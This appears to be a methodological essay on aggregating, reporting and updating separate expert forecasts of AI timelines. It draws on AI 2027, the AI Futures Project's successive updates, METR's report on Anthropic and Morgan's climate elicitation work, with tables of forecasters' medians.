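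Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a method that tests experts on related questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. The survey's questions about AI benchmarks seem like natural test questions for this method. People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same on them as those who expected it later, with mean scores of −0.014 and 0.059 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark results gave no good reason to weight either group more heavily.

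### Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

A reader can also compare the separate columns with aggregates from larger groups, though those groups are often asked a different question. In the AI Digest survey, half the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. To reach that milestone, machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work, so it is much more demanding than SC.

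The percentages are also easy to misread. They are shares of people, so "90% of forecasters expect it by 2040" does not mean that the group gives it a 90% chance by then. Each of those forecasters might have thought the chance was barely over half. To compare a survey with Lifland's interval, a reader needs the respondents' own distributions or an aggregate of them.

A combined forecast also depends on who answers. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Of the 73% of respondents who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. If each respondent counts equally, most of the weight goes to whichever community reads the newsletter.

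Organisers of an expert panel avoid this by choosing its members. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many such studies, advised organisers to include every major school of thought rather than aim for a representative sample (*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*). But careful selection doesn't prevent shared errors. Epoch AI pointed to a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, drastically underestimated how much AI would help users with biological tasks.

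A prediction market gives more weight to traders who stake more money, and it gives people an incentive to correct a price they think is wrong. But traders in a market on SC might have to tie up their money for decades, and outsiders might not be able to confirm that the milestone had been reached, because it concerns a system inside a company. A market price also doesn't include traders' reasons, so it can't show whether they disagree about feedback, codebases or something else.

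### The climate precedent

Climate researchers faced the same choice in the 1990s. For a study published in 1995, Morgan and the physicist David Keith interviewed 16 climate experts and reported each expert's judgments separately. One question was how much the Earth would warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled.

*Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) reprinted the chart, which gives each expert a row. A line runs from the lowest to the highest value the expert thought possible, with ticks at the 5th and 95th percentiles. A box covers the middle half of the distribution, and dots mark the mean and the median. Readers can see whether the experts are uncertain in the same way or confident about different answers, which a pooled curve would not show. The same design would suit AI timelines, with an arrow for tails that run off the chart.

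In these studies, the organisers typically published the experts' names without linking them to particular answers, to reduce peer pressure. AI 2027 named its forecasters, which exposes them to more pressure but lets others hold each of them accountable for their forecasts.

Morgan generally preferred to show the range of judgments without combining them. He argued that if experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft for public review, adds that an expert with unusual views may be right when all the others are wrong. It recommends working out what each expert's view implies for the decision, citing Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), among others.

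Morgan was firmest that nobody should combine forecasts before putting them into a nonlinear model. AI 2027's takeoff estimates show what can go wrong. For the step after superhuman AI researcher, FutureSearch paired 11.5 years of human-only work with a speed-up of about 12, and Kokotajlo and Lifland paired 19 years with about 60. If someone pooled the two inputs separately and ran a simulation, the step would take 1.6 years in runs that combined 19 years with a speed-up of 12, and 0.2 years in runs that combined 11.5 years with a speed-up of 60. Neither side proposed either combination. An organiser can avoid this by running the model separately for each forecaster and pooling only the final dates.

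Morgan's warning about different models applies less to AI 2027's three timelines columns, because the forecasters mostly put different numbers into the same model. It would apply fully to combining Lifland's forecast with Erdil's. Forecasts that share a model are the easiest to combine sensibly, but their errors are the least likely to cancel. Adding a forecaster who uses a different model could improve accuracy more, but it makes the aggregate harder to interpret.

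A group can also reach one answer by discussion. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan reported that consensus judgments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, may often be narrower than those of individual researchers. A linear pool instead widens the range, because it adds the disagreement between experts to their own uncertainty. Morgan advised the panel to record each author's judgment before they began working towards a consensus. For AI timelines, that would mean collecting forecasts before the forecasters hear about each other's models.

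### When a decision needs one number

The best reply to Morgan is that people have to make decisions that depend on an uncertain date, which means giving that date some probability, at least implicitly. If the publisher doesn't combine the forecasts, readers will do it in their heads, perhaps by taking the middle column or the one they already agreed with. The publisher usually knows more than readers do about which estimates are independent.

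A decision does not always require an aggregate. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of SC by the end of 2027 is above 10%. In the worked example, all three forecasters put the chance above 10%, so they would all recommend the precaution, and their disagreement does not affect the decision. If the threshold were 60%, they would all advise against it.

At a threshold of 30%, Jurkovic and Lifland would take the precaution and FutureSearch would not. The aggregate doesn't settle the matter either, because all three rules give more than 30% with one share per column and less than 30% with one share per person. Someone facing this decision needs to defend a set of weights, or learn more about the cruxes before acting.

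Publishing both the separate forecasts and an aggregate serves readers with different thresholds, if the publisher states the aggregation rule and the weights. The main risk is that people will quote the aggregate alone, much as they remembered AI 2027's headline chart but not its table. Printing the individual figures in the same sentence would help, as in "35%, from forecasts of 21%, 34% and 50%". Releasing the full curves would also let readers who disagree with the weights use their own.

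## Reporting and updating separate forecasts

Readers can come away with a single date even when the publisher never combines the forecasts. AI 2027 had to set its story in particular years, and many people took 2027 to be the team's consensus. Later updates were also difficult because the forecasters revised their views at different times and some stopped taking part.

### The headline date

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they did not know exactly when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

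The most likely year is a poor headline figure because it may change little even when the rest of a forecast changes substantially. When Lifland revised his benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, its median date for SC became 15 months later, but the most likely year only went from 2027 to 2027 and 2028 being about equally likely.

Comparing one forecast's most likely year with another's median is worse. Several news outlets did something close to that in January 2026, when they reported a retreat because the AI Futures Project had just published a new model with later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a Guardian story, began with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie, a technology news site, reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously "in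 the early 2030s, rather than in 2027", and had moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

AI Futures Project replied later that month with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which identified the same two mistakes in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. All four compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. They also presented that date as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default.

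TechCentral.ie's figures seem to have the same problems. Kokotajlo's own median for autonomous coding was late 2029, not the early 2030s. A fair comparison also gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035.

The team accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It then changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. That makes stories about Kokotajlo more likely to be accurate, but a reporter could now mistake his forecast for the whole team's. Showing both forecasters' curves by default would be safer.

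The stories could also leave readers thinking that AI progress had been disappointing, but slow progress explains little of the change. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for SC and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced about four of those five years to changes in how it modelled AI's help with research, computing power and the growth of the workforce. Only 0.6 years came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier inputs implied. Anyone who announces a new date should say how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from corrections to the model.

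### Columns revised at different times

Only Lifland revised his forecast in May 2025, moving his time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the upper end of his 80% interval from 2039 to 2052. He wrote that his co-authors did not necessarily endorse the section describing the revision. Lifland and Jurkovic handled this well in the summary table by keeping the April rows and adding rows dated May 2025, with "N/A" under Jurkovic and FutureSearch.

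The gap between Lifland's and FutureSearch's benchmarks-and-gaps medians shrank from 37 months to 22 because Lifland updated his forecast and FutureSearch did not. A reader who ignored when each forecast was made would wrongly conclude that the two had converged. Most of Lifland's changes corrected the model that both had used, so the same corrections would probably have moved FutureSearch's median later too.

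The team could have rerun the corrected model with the other forecasters' April inputs and labelled the result "May model, April inputs". This would have kept the columns comparable without attributing a new opinion to anyone. It would not have worked for every change, because Lifland also added new inputs, such as a schedule for when the time horizon's growth might start to accelerate, and Jurkovic and FutureSearch would have had to supply their own values for these.

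Lifland's column also had a gap, because he had not published a new final view. It showed a new model median of March 2030 alongside his final view from April, which was also 2030. This made it look as if he had stopped allowing extra time for what the model left out. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

Correcting one forecaster's written reasoning can also affect other forecasters' columns. In December 2025, the team added a note that Lifland had misestimated how long it would take to make AI coders cheap and fast enough. His two calculations, done correctly, would have given 0.7 and 1.9 years, but his published median was 6.9 months. The note names only Lifland, although Jurkovic had relied on the same reasoning. When a team publishes a correction, it should therefore list everyone who relied on the faulty step and ask them whether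 they want to change their numbers.

### The updates from December 2025 to August 2026

From December 2025, the forecasts used a new milestone, the automated coder (AC). AC is reached when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AC is similar to SC but somewhat less demanding.

Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the same model with his own inputs and explained how he had adjusted the result. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. He trusted the model more than his intuition that AC could not be more than five years away, but still gave that intuition some weight. He also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, but readers could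 not assess that information.

Kokotajlo also listed what would change his mind. For example, he would take it as evidence for earlier dates if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and as evidence for later dates if it only doubled. Writing such a list in advance lets readers check whether a forecaster's revisions follow from the evidence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new measurements, they lowered their estimates of how long AI's time horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5.

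Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one. That removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so perhaps a third of his shift came from a lower estimate of what AC requires rather than from faster progress towards it.

The April post explains why each forecast moved, but not why the two remained about two years apart, which a reader asked about in the comments. An update to separate forecasts should explain both, since the reasons for a shared shift may be unrelated to the disagreement.

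The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was published in August and included a forecast by Brendan Halstead for the first time. The authors estimated AC's arrival in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI). Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model used them to combine the results in a linear pool, giving one distribution per author. The authors did not combine these distributions into one.

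| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agreed on how soon AC might arrive, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other, but disagreed far more about how late it might arrive. A headline with only the medians would not have shown either fact.

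The uplift method has a simple version that readers can check. If uplift is now *u*, AC requires an uplift of *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, AC will arrive in

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for AC and a doubling time of 5 months, which put AC 21 months away, in May 2028. If uplift were already 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, AC would be 13 months away. The full model gives earlier dates than the simple version, partly because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

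Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave him basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. But one person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for it. Agreement between methods within one person's column is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

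The August post also disclosed that the forecasters had not all been answering the same question. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. They decided that every forecast from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the August columns easier to compare with each other, but part of any change from earlier forecasts might come from the new condition.

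### The agreement of November 2026

The separate forecasts converged less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They now defined SAR roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The post's opening summary omits the names of those who gave the lowest and highest figures, though 35% and 65% could lead to quite different decisions.

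These were big changes from August, when Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029 and nobody on the team expected it sooner. Lifland had put AC, an easier milestone, at January 2030, so his date for SAR must have moved by about two years or more.

The press again got a number wrong. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news story whose title means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his position", reported the forecast accurately in its text, but the summary attached to the page gave the change in the SAR forecast as five months. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by at least a year. Five months was how far AI's estimated effect on research was ahead of the AI 2027 story.

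The authors said the biggest reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of many tests. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

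Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, and those values would put AI's effect between 1.08-fold and 2.5-fold. METR described the 80% as a guess. It had also concluded that faster growth in the computing power used to train models could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

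Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. To raise a 4% probability to 50%, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. METR's access to internal data may justify that much trust in the measurement, and the authors had good reason to doubt a model they had already corrected several times. But the surprising result could also come from an error in the measurement.

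The authors ran several extrapolations rather than relying only on METR's figure. Most dated SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these extrapolations were not independent either. One extended a graph that Anthropic had published about its own automation. Another kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI's effect matched METR's estimate, and gave a median of February 2027. Filtering on a shared number tends to bring forecasts closer together, because it discards the runs in which the forecasters' different inputs led to different speed-ups.

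The authors also influence each other. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By April 2025, their medians were three years apart. Lifland attributed one of his shifts at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline by a year, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him.

The November agreement therefore shows that six colleagues found the same evidence strong enough to outweigh their earlier differences. Their agreement carries some weight, especially Lifland's, since he had repeatedly set his dates later than the dates from his models. But it is much closer to one reading of METR's report than to six separate confirmations that SAR is near.

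People outside the team read the same report and disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting and thought much of the update should have happened months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that faster computing for experiments, rather than training, was a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI's share would be below 80%. Tadepalli's other objection concerned the step from SAR to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence on that. This objection weakens the case for the 35 to 65% range more than the case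 for SAR in 2027.

### Forecasters who drop out

Neither FutureSearch nor Jurkovic has a column in the forecasts of December 2025, April 2026 or August 2026. FutureSearch had forecast the latest dates of the original three, so its absence makes the group's forecast look earlier even if nobody changed their mind. Leaving out its column lowers the average of the April 2025 final medians from 2030 to 2029 and shrinks their range from five years to two.

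In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch defended its doubts by asking whether AI companies were putting their resources into speeding up their own research. It found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on this, while OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products.

That assessment has held up, though awkwardly for FutureSearch. FutureSearch argued that many companies would put commercial success first, but a fast takeoff needs only one company that does not, and METR later found the acceleration at the company FutureSearch had singled out. A new forecast from FutureSearch would be especially useful now because it would show whether METR's report also persuades a forecaster who started from a later date.

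The retrospective also shows why old forecasts need to stay easy to find. FutureSearch recalled predicting that SC would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Its final median was about eight and a half years from April 2025, which is roughly three times as long as Jurkovic expected but less than twice as long as Lifland expected.

### Keeping a record

A record of separate forecasts should give the date and milestone of every entry and keep a place for people who have stopped contributing. For AI 2027's forecasters and their successors, the final medians look like this:

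| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | none | 2030 | none | 2028 | 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 | none | none | none |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none | none | none |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | none | none |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | probably 2027 | probably 2027 | none | none |

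Lifland forecast 2030 for SC in April 2025 and 2030 for the easier AC in August 2026, so he had become a little more cautious. Without the milestone column, his view would seem unchanged.

Old versions of forecasts also matter, because readers can use them to check reported changes. The April 2026 post gives early 2032 as Lifland's previous AC median, but in December he had written mid-2032. He may have revised it in January, when the team saved a new set of forecasts. Readers can check this on the model's website, which keeps forecasts at addresses that include the forecaster's name and the date. Links to forecasts need updating too. After the April update, the note on AI 2027's front page still linked to the January 2026 forecasts as the authors' "latest forecasts".

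Individual forecasts also help readers catch mistakes. Sentinel, a forecasting group, published a combined estimate for artificial superintelligence with a "median of medians" of 2039, then corrected it to 2031. It listed the five forecasters' medians only when a reader asked. They were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. If Sentinel had published that list with the original figure, readers could have seen that the middle value was 2031.

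When someone revises a forecast, the publisher should name them and state whether the evidence, the model or the question changed. When someone stops contributing, the publisher should give the date of their last forecast and, if the forecaster is willing to share it, their reason for stopping. The publisher can also ask whether the old forecast still reflects their view, which takes them much less time to answer than making a new forecast.
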